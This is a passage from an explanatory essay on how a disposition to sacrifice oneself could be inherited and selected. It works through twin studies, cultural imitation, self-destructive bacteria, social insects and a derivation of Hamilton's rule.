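A heritability of 0.3 for courage means that 30% of the variation in courage between people in a population is due to additive genetic differences. It does not mean that 30% of one woman's courage comes from her genes and 70% from her upbringing. A thoroughly genetic trait can have a low heritability. People have ten fingers because of their genes, for example, but many people with fewer than ten lost some in accidents.

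Heritability also depends on the population's environment. Bruce Walsh describes a method in which breeders divide a field into blocks and choose the best plants within each. Conditions vary less within a block than across the whole field, so genes account for a larger share of the differences between plants, and heritability goes up even though the plants are the same. The same reasoning applies to people's willingness to take risks for others. Suppose genes contribute 0.3 units of variance to this trait and circumstances contribute 0.7, so that heritability is 0.3. If everyone began to receive much the same upbringing, and the contribution of circumstances fell to 0.3, heritability would rise to 0.5 without any change in anyone's genes.

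A highly heritable trait can still be easy to change. If a new way of raising children made everyone more generous by the same amount, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the heritability.

### A failed vote when people inherit a disposition

People either press blue or don't, but their willingness to press it presumably varies by degrees. Geneticists model some diseases this way, assuming that everyone has some underlying liability and that those above a threshold fall ill. If willingness to press blue follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people press blue when their willingness exceeds a cut-off, then the cut-off must be 0.253 for 40% to press blue.

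Blue loses, and everyone above the cut-off dies before having children. The mean disposition of the survivors is minus the height of the curve at the cut-off, 0.386, divided by the share who survive, 0.6. This is −0.644, so the survivors are on average 0.64 standard deviations less disposed to press blue than the population was before the vote. By the breeder's equation, the next generation's mean is −0.644*h*², and the share of it that presses blue is

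1 − Φ(0.253 + 0.644*h*²)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The GitHub user sashagusev published code that applies the same formula to disease. With a heritability of zero, 40% of the next generation press blue. With a heritability of 0.3, 32.8% do, and with a heritability of 1, 18.5%.

Even a fully heritable disposition to press blue does not die out in one round. Many survivors were just below the cut-off for pressing blue, and they carry many of the same genes as the people who died. Sexual reproduction shuffles those genes, so two red-pressers can have a child who is more disposed to press blue than either of them. If children were instead exact copies of one parent, every survivor's child would be below the cut-off and blue would disappear in one round.

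The calculation assumes that many genes of small effect add up to produce the disposition, and that the survivors pair at random and have equal numbers of children on average. It also assumes that the spread of dispositions stays the same, which is not quite true, because the deaths remove one end of the distribution. Allowing for this lowers the result from 18.5% to about 14% if heritability is 1, but only from 32.8% to 32.5% if it is 0.3.

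The assumption that the cut-off stays fixed is more doubtful. Children who know that blue lost last time, and that everyone who chose it died, have a good reason to press red whatever their genes. If the memory of the defeat raised the cut-off by half a standard deviation, blue would fall from 40% to 23% even if disposition were not inherited at all. But an upbringing that raised everyone's disposition by a fifth of a standard deviation would fully offset the genetic loss at a heritability of 0.3.

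### Repeated votes and late deaths

If the vote takes place in every generation under the same assumptions, blue's share declines as follows:

| Heritability | Before the first vote | After 1 failed vote | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 17% |
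| 0.5 | 40% | 28% | 21% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 18% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Exact copying | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection weakens as blue becomes rarer, because fewer people die and the survivors differ less from the whole population. At a heritability of 0.3, the first vote lowers blue's share by seven points and the fifth by less than three. After ten votes, about 9% still press blue. Blue's share never rises, though, and Darwin's argument holds in this model for any heritability above zero, given enough votes.

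A single vote has a limited effect on the next generation. Blue loses only if it has no more than half the votes, so at most half the population dies. In that extreme case, the survivors' mean disposition would be 0.80 standard deviations lower. With a heritability of 0.3, blue would fall from 50% to about 41% in the next generation. For a rare trait, the effect is tiny. The code by sashagusev includes a schizophrenia-like condition that affects 1% of people and has a heritability of 0.8. If nobody with the condition had children, its frequency in the next generation would be 0.94%, because people without the condition carry nearly all the genes that contribute to it.

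The effect halves if only one sex faces the danger. Bruce Walsh gives the rule that the selection differential, *S*, is the average of the male and female values. If only men had to vote, and the surviving men fathered all the children, the share voting blue would fall from 40% to 36%, rather than to 33%, at a heritability of 0.3.

Even a small change can last, because changes in gene frequencies do not fade when selection stops. After a single failed vote, blue would stay at 33% until something else changed it. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter on the breeder's equation, the response to one generation of selection is reasonably predictable, but later responses are much less so because selection alters the genetic variation it acts on. Selection may also change direction. In the medium ground finches of Daphne Major in the Galápagos, selection on the birds' traits reversed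 several times over a few decades, according to LibreTexts.

The age at which people die matters as much as how many die. If the vote came after people had already had nine-tenths of their children, a blue-presser would lose a tenth of their fitness instead of all of it. Blue would then fall from 40% to 39.5% at a heritability of 0.3. If everyone had finished having children, the selection differential would be zero, unless losing a parent or grandparent harmed the descendants' own chances of surviving and reproducing.

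### Twin studies of altruism and trust

How quickly blue declines therefore depends on how heritable the disposition is, and most of the evidence about people comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a greater resemblance between identical twins suggests genetic influence. A common rough estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins.

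For *Altruism and Genetics* (1984), Rushton, Fulker and colleagues posted questionnaires to about 1,400 pairs of adult twins on a London register and received usable answers from 573 pairs. About 70% of the sample were women, and most of the twins came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families. One questionnaire asked how often they had done each of 20 things, such as giving directions to a stranger or donating blood. The other two measured empathy and nurturance (the inclination to look after others).

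| Questionnaire | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Rough heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.53 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Empathy | 0.54 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Nurturance | 0.49 | 0.14 | 72% |

In a fuller statistical model, genes accounted for about half of the variation on each scale, and the home the twins shared accounted for almost none. However, the model fitted poorly for empathy and nurturance until Rushton and colleagues analysed men and women separately.

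The rough estimates are probably too high for the breeder's equation, which uses only additive genetic effects, those that parents pass on regardless of which other genes the child receives. Some genes act only in combinations, which reproduction breaks up. Identical twins share all of these combinations and fraternal twins share few, so a fraternal correlation well below half the identical one suggests that combinations matter. If the shared home has no effect and all the combinations are between the two copies of a single gene, the additive share is four times the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. This gives 47% for altruism, 26% for empathy and 7% for nurturance. These figures are very uncertain because the fraternal correlations come from 179 pairs, but they show that counting only additive effects can change the estimates a lot.

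Heritabilities are lower when twins play for money. In the trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the sum, and the stranger decides how much to return. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives the results from Cesarini and colleagues, who ran the game with Swedish and American twins in 2008. The amounts sent by identical twins correlated at 0.25 in Sweden and 0.13 in the United States, and those sent by fraternal twins at 0.01 and 0.07. The estimated heritability was 20% in Sweden (confidence interval 3% to 38%) and 10% in the United States (4% to 21%).

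Other studies of trust have produced conflicting results. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014) found virtually no genetic influence on trust in a population-based sample of 1,012 people. In the experiment reported in *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genes explained some of the variation in sending, but upbringing explained the variation in taking. If people press red mainly out of distrust, as Kreuder suggested some do, the red-pressers' motive might be less heritable than the blue-pressers'.

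### Evidence from DNA

Researchers can also estimate how much of a trait's variation is associated with measured differences in DNA. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* combines this method with a twin study. The twin estimates of heritability were 57% for trust in people generally and 51% for trust in friends, but the additive parts were only 35% and 14%. Common genetic variants (DNA differences that many people carry) explained about 7% of the variation in general trust and 6% in trust in friends. Rarer variants may account for some of the gap, and combinations of genes may account for more of it. If heritability were only 7%, a failed vote would lower blue's share from 40% to about 38%.

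DNA studies can struggle to separate the effects of genes from those of the home, because parents provide both. *Learning to give* (2026) addresses this by comparing siblings in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, who share a home but differ in which of their parents' genes they received. It uses polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects, for education and cognitive performance. According to its subtitle, both genes and the shared environment contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to benefit others. Some of the apparent effect of a generous person's genes may therefore come from the family that person grew up in.

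*Real-life helping behaviours in North America*, a genome-wide search for variants linked to helping, cites twin studies that typically estimate the heritability of prosocial behaviour at between 10% and 60%, depending on the twins' age and what the researchers measure. Averaging these estimates would not help much, since empathy, blood donation and sending money to a stranger may be different traits.

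### From blood donation to a lethal choice

None of these studies measured a choice that could kill the person making it. Giving directions takes a minute, and a trust game costs a few dollars or kronor. Behavior at these small stakes does seem to reflect something stable about people. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that cooperation in experimental games was consistent across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. But someone who reliably shares money may still not risk their life for another person.

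A life-or-death choice also depends on a person's attitude to danger. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, applied the twin method to both generosity and risk-taking. Knowing how heritable each trait is would not be enough to work out how heritable self-sacrifice is, because a reckless egoist and a cautious altruist might both refuse to enter a burning building to save someone.

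The lower estimates, from the games, are probably a better guide than those from the questionnaires. A questionnaire averages over 20 kinds of behaviour, so accidents of mood and circumstance partly cancel out. Rushton and colleagues also corrected their estimates for the questionnaires' remaining unreliability, which raised the genetic share for altruism from 51% to 60%. That correction makes sense for measuring a person's lasting character. But selection in the button game acts on a single press, and any fear or confusion the person felt at that moment adds to the variation that children do not inherit.

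A reasonable guess for the heritability of the disposition is 0.1 to 0.5. According to the table, a failed vote would then reduce blue's share from 40% to between 38% and 28%. The argument for immediate extinction depends on exact copying, which is far outside what the evidence supports.

### Learning from parents, peers and martyrs

People also learn how to behave, and the Price equation applies to learning as well as to genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, for example, uses it to follow changes in language. But cultural inheritance does not automatically protect altruists. In *Cooperation*, a teaching unit from the Cultural Evolution Society, Paul Smaldino explains that if children copy their parents, a trait spreads according to how many children its bearers have, as a genetic trait would. If people instead copy whoever is most successful, successful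 strategies spread at the expense of the others. Altruists who die young, before having children, are at a disadvantage in both cases, because they have no children to copy them and few people would call them successful.

Self-sacrifice can survive through learning only if children take after people who are not their parents and who did not prosper. Frank describes Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extension of the Price equation to populations in which some newcomers have no ancestor in the previous generation. These newcomers can be immigrants or, in culture, new ideas. A child of red-pressers who grows up to imitate a dead hero is a similar case, because the child's choice does not come from anyone in the family tree.

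A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that a share *x* of the population presses blue, loses and dies childless. All the children in the next generation have red-pressing parents. A fraction *m* of them model themselves on someone outside the family, living or dead, and the rest copy their parents. Each dead blue-presser attracts *k* times as many imitators as each living red-presser. The share of the next generation that presses blue is then

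*x*′ = *m* × *kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)

When blue-pressers are rare, this is close to *mkx*, so their share grows if *mk* is greater than 1, meaning that each martyr inspires more than one child on average. If 40% of children look outside the family and martyrs are no more attractive than anyone else (*k* = 1), the blue share falls from 40% to 16% and then to 6%. If martyrs are five times as attractive, it instead settles at 25%, so a quarter of the population would die childless in every generation and the disposition would persist indefinitely.

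If 80% of children looked outside the family and *k* were still 5, blue's share would rise from 40% in a failed vote to 62% in the next. Blue would then win, so nobody would die and there would be no new martyrs to admire. If children then copied their parents or other adults at random, blue's share would stay at 62%. For martyrs to produce a majority in this way, *m* must be more than one half, because every blue-presser in the new generation must come from the children who look outside the family.

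The twin studies also bear on this model. Rushton and colleagues found almost no effect of the shared home on altruism, which suggests that differences in what parents teach do little to explain why some adults are more altruistic than others. Teaching could still have an effect, because twin studies measure only the causes of differences within a population. If every child in a country grows up with the same stories about heroes, those stories could make everyone braver without affecting the correlations.

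The weakest part of the model is the assumption that *k* is large. After a failed vote, only red-pressers are left to tell the story, and they have an interest in remembering the dead as fools. The dead saved no one, so they would have no grateful survivors to honour them, as a soldier who died saving his comrades would. Many people also revere saints whose deaths they would not choose for themselves.

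Genes could also undermine the process. If some children are genetically more inclined than others to learn from people outside the family, they are also more likely to press blue and die, so *m* would decline over the generations. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1990 that such a trait might survive anyway, because people who readily learn from others pick up many useful skills along with the occasional harmful ideal. If this readiness raised a person's expected number of children by 10% and led one person in twenty to an early death, people with the trait would still have 4.5% more children on average. The trait would need a much larger benefit if the fatal choice came up in every generation. In the example where blue settles at 25%, about 62% of the children who look outside the family take a martyr as their model and die, so the survivors among them would need to have 2.7 times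 as many children as everyone else to make up for it.

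## When only some carriers of a gene sacrifice themselves

A gene that made every carrier die for others before having children would vanish in one generation, no matter how many lives those deaths saved. A gene that gave each carrier a one-in-three chance of doing so might survive. Two-thirds of its carriers would live, and if the deaths of the others helped them enough, they could leave more offspring than all the carriers would have left if none had died.

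The dice-rollers in the last section had no inherited differences, so the deaths of those who pressed blue did not change how the next generation voted. Those deaths helped nobody, but some bacteria die in a way that greatly helps the survivors, so biologists can test the idea in the laboratory.

### Salmonella that die in the gut wall

*Salmonella typhimurium*, a common cause of food poisoning, usually grows poorly in the gut because the resident bacteria outcompete it. Inflammation suppresses the residents, and *Salmonella* can cause inflammation by invading the gut wall. The immune system then kills the invaders, so the cells that remove the competition die in the process, according to ETH Zurich's announcement of its researchers' findings (2008).

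In 2008, Martin Ackermann, Wolf-Dietrich Hardt, Michael Doebeli and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the bacteria split into two groups. One invades, triggers the inflammation and dies, while the other stays in the gut cavity and multiplies once the competitors are gone. All the cells are clones, so no genetic difference determines which ones invade. When a cell divides, its daughters receive slightly different amounts of its contents by chance, and their gene networks can amplify these small differences into large ones. Biologists call such random variation between genetically identical cells phenotypic noise.

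To invade, a *Salmonella* cell needs a needle-like apparatus that injects proteins into the host's cells. About a quarter of the *Salmonella* in an infected mouse's gut produce it, according to *Teamwork against mutant free riders* (2013), an article from Eawag, the Swiss institute for aquatic research. The others can start producing it at any time.

Ackermann and colleagues called this behaviour self-destructive cooperation. In their mathematical model, a cell inherits only a probability of destroying itself. According to a commentary in the Evolution and Medicine Review (2008), a gene for self-destruction can persist only if some carriers do not destroy themselves, because otherwise no carrier would be left to benefit.

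The model also requires assortment, meaning that cells with a higher inherited chance of dying must, on average, live where they receive more of the benefit. This can happen when only a few cells start each infection, because their descendants share the gut mostly with copies of themselves. The experiments with infected mice matched the essential features of the model.

Doebeli's summary in *Salmonella Bacteria Lay Down their Lives for the Common 'Good'*, a University of British Columbia press release, lists only two conditions: enough of the population must carry the genes, and some carriers must not go through with the sacrifice. This makes the result sound easier to achieve than it is, because without assortment the genes would disappear even if both conditions were met.

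### How many deaths are best for a group of clones

A simplified example, which is an illustration and not Ackermann and colleagues' own model, shows what each condition contributes. Suppose that cells live in groups of clones and that a fraction *q* of each group dies. Without any deaths, each cell would leave one descendant. The deaths raise this to 1 + *bq* for each survivor, where *b* measures how much good they do. The output per original cell is therefore

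(1 − *q*)(1 + *bq*)

With *b* = 3, the results are:

| Share that dies | Descendants per survivor | Output per original cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Two thirds | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| All | – | 0 |

The group does best if a third of its cells die. If two-thirds die, it does no better than if none die. In general, the best share of deaths is (*b* − 1)/(2*b*), and if *b* is 1 or less, the group does best with no deaths.

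The best share never exceeds one half in this formula, but only because each extra death adds the same amount to a survivor's output. The share varies much more among real species. West and Cooper, in *Division of labour in microorganisms*, give the example of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, in which about 20% of the cells die to form a stalk that holds up the spores. In the alga *Volvox*, over 99% of the cells give up reproduction to keep the colony afloat.

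Some evidence supports the prediction that an intermediate share is best. West and Cooper report that *Salmonella* mutants had lower fitness if more or fewer of their cells than usual produced the invasion apparatus. A simulation of toxin-producing *E. coli* in *Bet-hedging in bacteriocin producing Escherichia coli populations* gave a similar result. The toxin kills competitors and frees up resources, but if too many cells make it, the strain reproduces too slowly to benefit.

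Chance is an unreliable way to choose which cells die in a small group. If each of four cells has a one-in-three chance of dying, there is a 20% chance that none dies and the group gets no benefit. In a group of thousands, the share that dies will be very close to a third. West and Cooper therefore expect phenotypic noise to be more common in large groups and signals between cells to be more common in small ones. Some cyanobacteria, which grow in long filaments, use signals to space out the cells that specialise in capturing nitrogen.

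### Why the gene also needs assortment

Suppose instead that the cells do not live in groups of clones, and that the benefit of every death spreads evenly through a well-mixed population. Some cells carry a silent version of the gene, which never causes self-destruction. Every survivor has 1 + *bQ* descendants, where *Q* is the share of the whole population that dies. Silent cells all survive, so this is also their average. A fraction *q* of the cells with the active gene die, so their average is (1 − *q*)(1 + *bQ*). As in the donation game, the benefit cancels out of the comparison. If *q* is one third, silent cells leave 1.5 times as many descendants as the others. Starting from 1% of the population, they become the majority in 12 generations, and average output falls from 1.33 towards 1 as they spread.

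Most cases lie between these two extremes. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the cells with which a cell shares the benefits are its clones, and that the rest are a random sample of the population. The evolutionarily stable chance of self-destruction is then

*q* = (*ab* − 1)/(*b*(1 + *a*))

provided that *ab* is greater than 1. Otherwise it is zero. With *b* = 3, this gives:

| Share of clones (*a*) | Stable chance of self-destruction | Output per cell |
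|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| One third | 0% | 1.00 |
| Half | 11% | 1.19 |
| Three quarters | 24% | 1.31 |
| All | 33% | 1.33 |

Self-sacrifice needs both partial expression and sufficient assortment to persist. Without sufficient assortment, silent cells take over. Without partial expression, the gene would kill all its carriers, and its output would be zero in every row of the table.

Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, state that all strong altruism requires assortment, not just altruism in bacteria. Altruism is strong when cooperators gain nothing from their own contributions, and a cell that dies in the gut wall is a clear example.

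In nature, nearly all the cells in a fruiting body (the stalk and its spores) of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* are close genetic copies of one another. When researchers kept mixed cultures of less closely related cells, the cultures lost the ability to form fruiting bodies.

### Sorting self-destroying bacteria into small groups

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, tested how much assortment is necessary. They used *E. coli* engineered to burst when exposed to an antibiotic, releasing an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down. A silent strain neither burst nor made the enzyme. A robot divided a mixture of the two strains among hundreds of tiny wells, and the few cells in each well multiplied. The robot then exposed the cells to the antibiotic and pooled the survivors.

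In Wen and colleagues' model, wells with only silent cells produce nothing, because no enzyme protects them. In wells with both strains, the self-destroying cells die and the silent ones take over. Wells with only the self-destroying strain recover and grow just as large. If the strains start out equally common, the model predicts the following for 1,000 wells:

| Average founders per well | Empty | Only self-destroying | Only silent | Both strains | Self-destroying share afterwards |
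|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 368 | 239 | 239 | 155 | 61% |
| Two | 135 | 233 | 233 | 400 | 37% |

In the experiment, the self-destroying strain became more common relative to its competitor when wells had fewer than about 1.5 founders on average, and less common when they had more. This condition is demanding because it requires most groups to descend from one or two cells.

Over several rounds with an average of two founders, however, the model predicts that the self-destroying strain's share would stop falling at about 20%. As that strain becomes rarer, more of the silent cells end up in wells without it and die. This prediction assumes that even one self-destroying founder can save a mixed group. Higher doses of antibiotic also helped the self-destroying strain, because the enzyme released in mixed wells was then too little for the silent cells to grow as well as they did at lower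 doses.

A few engineered cells survived the antibiotic, even in wells with no silent cells, and grew back once the enzyme had broken the antibiotic down. Without these survivors, the strain would have disappeared however carefully the robot had separated it from the other strain.

### Silent mutants in Salmonella

*Salmonella* faces the same problem from mutants that have lost the ability to invade. According to West and Cooper, such a mutant cannot spread within a host on its own but increases in frequency when it shares the host with normal *Salmonella*.

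Cells without the invasion apparatus have an advantage partly because they grow faster. Sturm, Heinemann and colleagues (2011), in *The Cost of Virulence*, filmed individual cells outside a host. Cells with the apparatus grew at about 0.7 per hour, doubling in about an hour, while the rest grew at about 1.3 per hour, doubling in about half an hour. The trait therefore slows growth even before any cell enters the gut wall.

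Diard, Garcia and colleagues (2013), in *Stabilization of cooperative virulence by the expression of an avirulent phenotype*, found that silent mutants arise during an infection and spread slowly. They also infected mice with a modified strain in which more cells produced the invasion apparatus. In these mice, silent mutants spread faster, the inflammation ended early, and the gut soon cleared the *Salmonella*.

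In the simplified model, if a quarter of the normal cells die in each generation, silent mutants leave 1.33 times as many descendants as normal cells and take 16 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority. If three-quarters die, the mutants leave four times as many and need only four generations. Normal cells that do not invade grow as fast as the mutants, so the more of them there are, the smaller the mutants' advantage.

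Slowing the mutants down may be enough if the infection reaches a new host in time. Eawag explains that mutants do well in a gut that other cells have inflamed, but cannot survive for long in a new host because they cannot produce any invaders. Normal *Salmonella* can start again from a cell that did not invade, because its descendants can still produce the apparatus. As long as few cells start each new infection, it therefore separates the two types much as Wen and colleagues' robot did.

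In a long infection, the mutants have more time to spread. *Evolution of Salmonella within Hosts*, a review, describes permanent loss of the apparatus as surprisingly frequent, usually through mutations in *hilD*, a gene that controls it. *The microbiota conditions a gut milieu* studied mice infected for up to 70 days and found that, by days 50 to 70, 82% of the bacterial clones that no longer made a key protein of the apparatus had *hilD* mutations. Infections like these can favour silent cells for weeks, even if the gene for invasion does better over many hosts.

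### Whether the invaders really sacrifice themselves

Some later work casts doubt on how much *Salmonella* invaders give up. *Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Exploits Cycling through Epithelial Cells* describes infections in enteroids, which are miniature guts grown in the laboratory. Bacteria entered the cells of the gut lining, multiplied there, and returned to the gut cavity when the lining shed the infected cells, so the invaders that returned had not sacrificed themselves. Enteroids lack most of an animal's immune system, though, so invaders probably survive more often in them than in a mouse.

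Bet-hedging could also explain why only some cells produce the apparatus. In bet-hedging, a strain does slightly worse in normal times but has some cells that will survive a disaster. *Bistable Expression of Virulence Genes in Salmonella* found that the cells that produce the apparatus form a subpopulation that tolerates antibiotics. This explanation requires no altruism, because the slow-growing cells are the ones that survive the antibiotic. A strain could benefit both from inflammation and from protection against antibiotics. But if that protection accounts for much of the benefit, *Salmonella* is weaker evidence that selection can maintain self-sacrifice.

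According to *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence*, the inflammation also helps some of *Salmonella*'s competitors, which are related species of gut bacteria. Those species do not carry the *Salmonella* genes for invasion, so any benefit they get reduces the assortment on which the trait depends.

### Bacteria that burst when they are already dying

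Many strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill closely related bacteria. A cell can release its colicin only by bursting, which kills it. Normally only a small fraction of a colony does this, and the surviving clones benefit. According to *Evolutionary Stabilization of Cooperative Toxin Production through a Bacterium-Plasmid-Phage Interplay*, selection favours colicin production more in structured habitats than in well-mixed ones. In a structured habitat, the toxin builds up around the colony that released it, so the killing makes room for that colony's clones.

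In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) found conditions in which nearly all the cells burst. They exposed one strain to a DNA-damaging colicin from another. At the highest dose, most cells died too quickly to respond, and only 6% burst. At a much lower dose, about 85% did. When they grew two colonies side by side, about 94% of the cells in some places near the boundary burst.

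In the simplified model, 85% is far too many cells to burst. To find out whether these cells would otherwise have survived, Granato and Foster gave the same dose to cells that could not burst. Most of them died anyway. A cell that is about to die has no future offspring to lose, so bursting barely reduces its reproduction and hardly counts as altruism by the strict definition. Selection can therefore favour bursting even if it helps nearby clones only slightly.

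These bacteria inherit a tendency to burst when damaged. Whether a cell bursts depends mainly on how close it is to the enemy colony, and in one experiment cells more than about a millimetre from the edge almost never burst. Selection can therefore favour a gene that makes doomed cells burst, even though a gene that made healthy cells burst just as often would ruin the colony.

### Worker ants and bees

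Sterile workers pose the same problem on a larger scale, since no queen could pass on a gene that made every female carrier sterile. Stark (2010) cites social insects as an example of the same genetic basis producing different behaviours. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) groups sterile workers with self-destroying bacteria because both help individuals that do not perform the behaviour themselves.

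Whether a honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depends mainly on how the workers feed it. A well-fed sister can therefore pass on a gene that makes poorly fed larvae develop into workers. Eawag overstates the similarity by saying that workers have the same genetic makeup as the queen, since they are usually her daughters and get half of their genes from a father. The fathers' genes also keep workers from being clones of one another, so it matters how likely each one is to share a particular gene with those she helps.

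Some insect workers die defending their colony. A honeybee's sting often tears out of her body, and workers of the "exploding ant" *Colobopsis cylindricus* rupture themselves to cover an enemy in a sticky yellow substance. Granato and Foster point out that the workers that make these attacks tend to be old and have little left to contribute to the colony. Like the bursting bacteria, they have less to lose than others in their colony.

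### Where a willingness to die could come from

Who dies for others often depends on circumstances, even among people, who are not clones. In an imaginary village, everyone would jump into a flooded river to save a stranger. In each generation, one villager in a hundred happens to be nearby when someone falls in, jumps in after them, and drowns before having children. The other 99 would have done the same, so the deaths don't change the inherited willingness to jump, as with the dice-rollers.

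This protection lasts only while everyone has the trait. Suppose a villager is born who would never jump, and his children take after him. If strangers are as likely to save his descendants as they are to save anyone else, his descendants have a 1% advantage in each generation. They would take about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, to grow from 1% of a large population to half. If a third of the willing villagers drowned in each generation, they would take only 12 generations. Selection still favours the people who never jump when the danger is rare, but the willing villagers decline very slowly, and in a small village drift might matter more than such a weak disadvantage.

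The failed button vote is less favourable to altruists than the river, because *b* is zero, so the best share of deaths is also zero. Even if everyone inherited the same 40% chance of pressing blue, a mutant who always pressed red would leave 1.67 times as many descendants as the others as long as blue kept losing.

The villagers' willingness to jump also doesn't explain how they all came to have it. The first person with the trait would have lived among people without it, and would have had the same 1% disadvantage. In bacteria, a new gene for self-destruction can overcome this problem if each new group starts from a single cell. With *b* = 3 and a one-in-three chance of dying, the first group of carriers would produce 1.33 descendants per cell while every other group produced one. Even then, some way of dying must exist before selection can act on it. Wen and colleagues mention the view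 that self-destruction in microbes began as a side effect of genes that were useful for something else. If so, the first deaths need not have helped other cells.

A human rescuer has no clones, except perhaps an identical twin. A new gene for jumping into rivers to rescue people could spread because of the lives it saves only if the people rescued were more likely than others to carry it, as they would be if rescuers mostly saved their own relatives.

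## When help goes to relatives or to other altruists

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked through such a river rescue in 1955, in a passage that Birch quotes in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*. A man carries a rare gene that makes him jump in after a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning himself. If the child is his brother or sister, there is an even chance that the child has the gene too, so ten such rescues save five copies of it and lose one. The ratio falls to 2.5 to one for a nephew, and to 1.25 to one for a first cousin, an advantage Haldane called "very slight". If rescuers save only first cousins once removed, more copies are lost than saved.

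Haldane is better known for a joke attributed to him, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. His student John Maynard Smith recalled him announcing this in a London pub in the 1950s, after calculating on the back of an envelope. Birch notes that nobody has conclusive proof that this happened.

Haldane thought that such genes could spread only in small populations, where most of the children in danger would be near relatives of the rescuer. William Hamilton removed this restriction with an idea that he announced in a short note in 1963 and worked out mathematically in a long paper in 1964. Birch credits him with showing that the spread of such genes requires neither a rare gene nor a small population. Individuals need only interact with relatives more often than they would by chance, either because they recognise their kin or because they stay near their birthplace.

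### Deriving Hamilton's rule

Let *p* be 1 for an individual who carries a gene for helping and 0 for one who does not, and let *p*′ be the same score for that individual's partner. Helpers lose *c*, and anyone whose partner is a helper gains *b*. An individual's fitness is then

*w* = *w*₀ − *cp* + *bp*′ + *ε*

where *w*₀ is the baseline and *ε* is luck that has nothing to do with either partner's genes. If children inherit the gene unchanged, the transmission term of the Price equation is zero, and only the covariance of fitness with the gene remains. Substituting the formula for fitness gives

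*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) = −*c* Var(*p*) + *b* Cov(*p*, *p*′)

The variance is positive as long as both types exist, so we can divide by it. The gene becomes more common when *b* × Cov(*p*, *p*′)/Var(*p*) is greater than *c*. Biologists call the ratio Cov(*p*, *p*′)/Var(*p*) relatedness, or *r*, and the condition becomes Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* takes the same steps for an individual with several partners, using their average score in place of *p*′.

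Relatedness is therefore a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts the partner's gene from an individual's own. When the scores are only 0 and 1, this slope is the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish individual's partner is one. In a large, well-mixed population the two chances are equal, so *r* is zero and the benefit drops out, as in the donation game. In a small, well-mixed population *r* is slightly negative, because nobody can be their own partner. For the population of eleven in the first section it is −0.1, which accounts for the altruists' extra disadvantage there.

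Relatedness is how much the recipient's chance of carrying the gene exceeds that of other people. It is not the share of DNA that two individuals have in common. Any two people share nearly all their DNA, so if that were what counted, selection would favour dying to save almost any two strangers. Suppose each child gets its single copy of the gene from one parent or the other at random. If 90% of the population are altruists, an altruist's full sibling is an altruist 95% of the time, and a selfish individual's sibling 45% of the time. If only 1% are altruists, the figures are 50.5% and 0.5%. The difference is 0.5 in both cases.

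Pairing every individual with a full sibling is enough to reverse the forty-generation decline in the first section, where *b* was 0.3 and *c* was 0.1. When 90% of the population are altruists, altruists then have a 68.5% chance of survival and selfish individuals 63.5%. Altruists stay five percentage points ahead however common they are, and would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 50 generations. With half-siblings as partners (*r* = 0.25), altruists would still decline, but they would trail by 2.5 points instead of ten.

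### Counting the rule in lives

Suppose that a rescuer dies with probability *d* and saves *k* relatives, each of whom would otherwise have died with probability *q*. The rescue saves *kq* lives on average, so selection favours it if

*rkq* > *d*

This assumes that the rescuer and each person rescued can expect to have the same number of children in future. It also leaves out parents who save their own children, because those children already count towards the parents' reproduction.

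| Who is saved | Rescuer's risk (*d*) | Chance that each would have died (*q*) | *rkq* | Effect on the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| Three siblings | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | Spreads |
| Four siblings | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | None |
| Eight first cousins | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| Nine first cousins | 100% | 100% | 1.13 | Spreads |
| One sibling and five first cousins | 100% | 100% | 1.13 | Spreads |
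| One first cousin | 5% | 100% | 0.13 | Spreads |
| One second cousin | 5% | 100% | 0.03 | Declines |
| One stranger | 5% | 100% | 0 | Declines |

When a man dies to save exactly two brothers or eight cousins, as in Haldane's examples, the gene for altruism stays, on average, as common as it was before.

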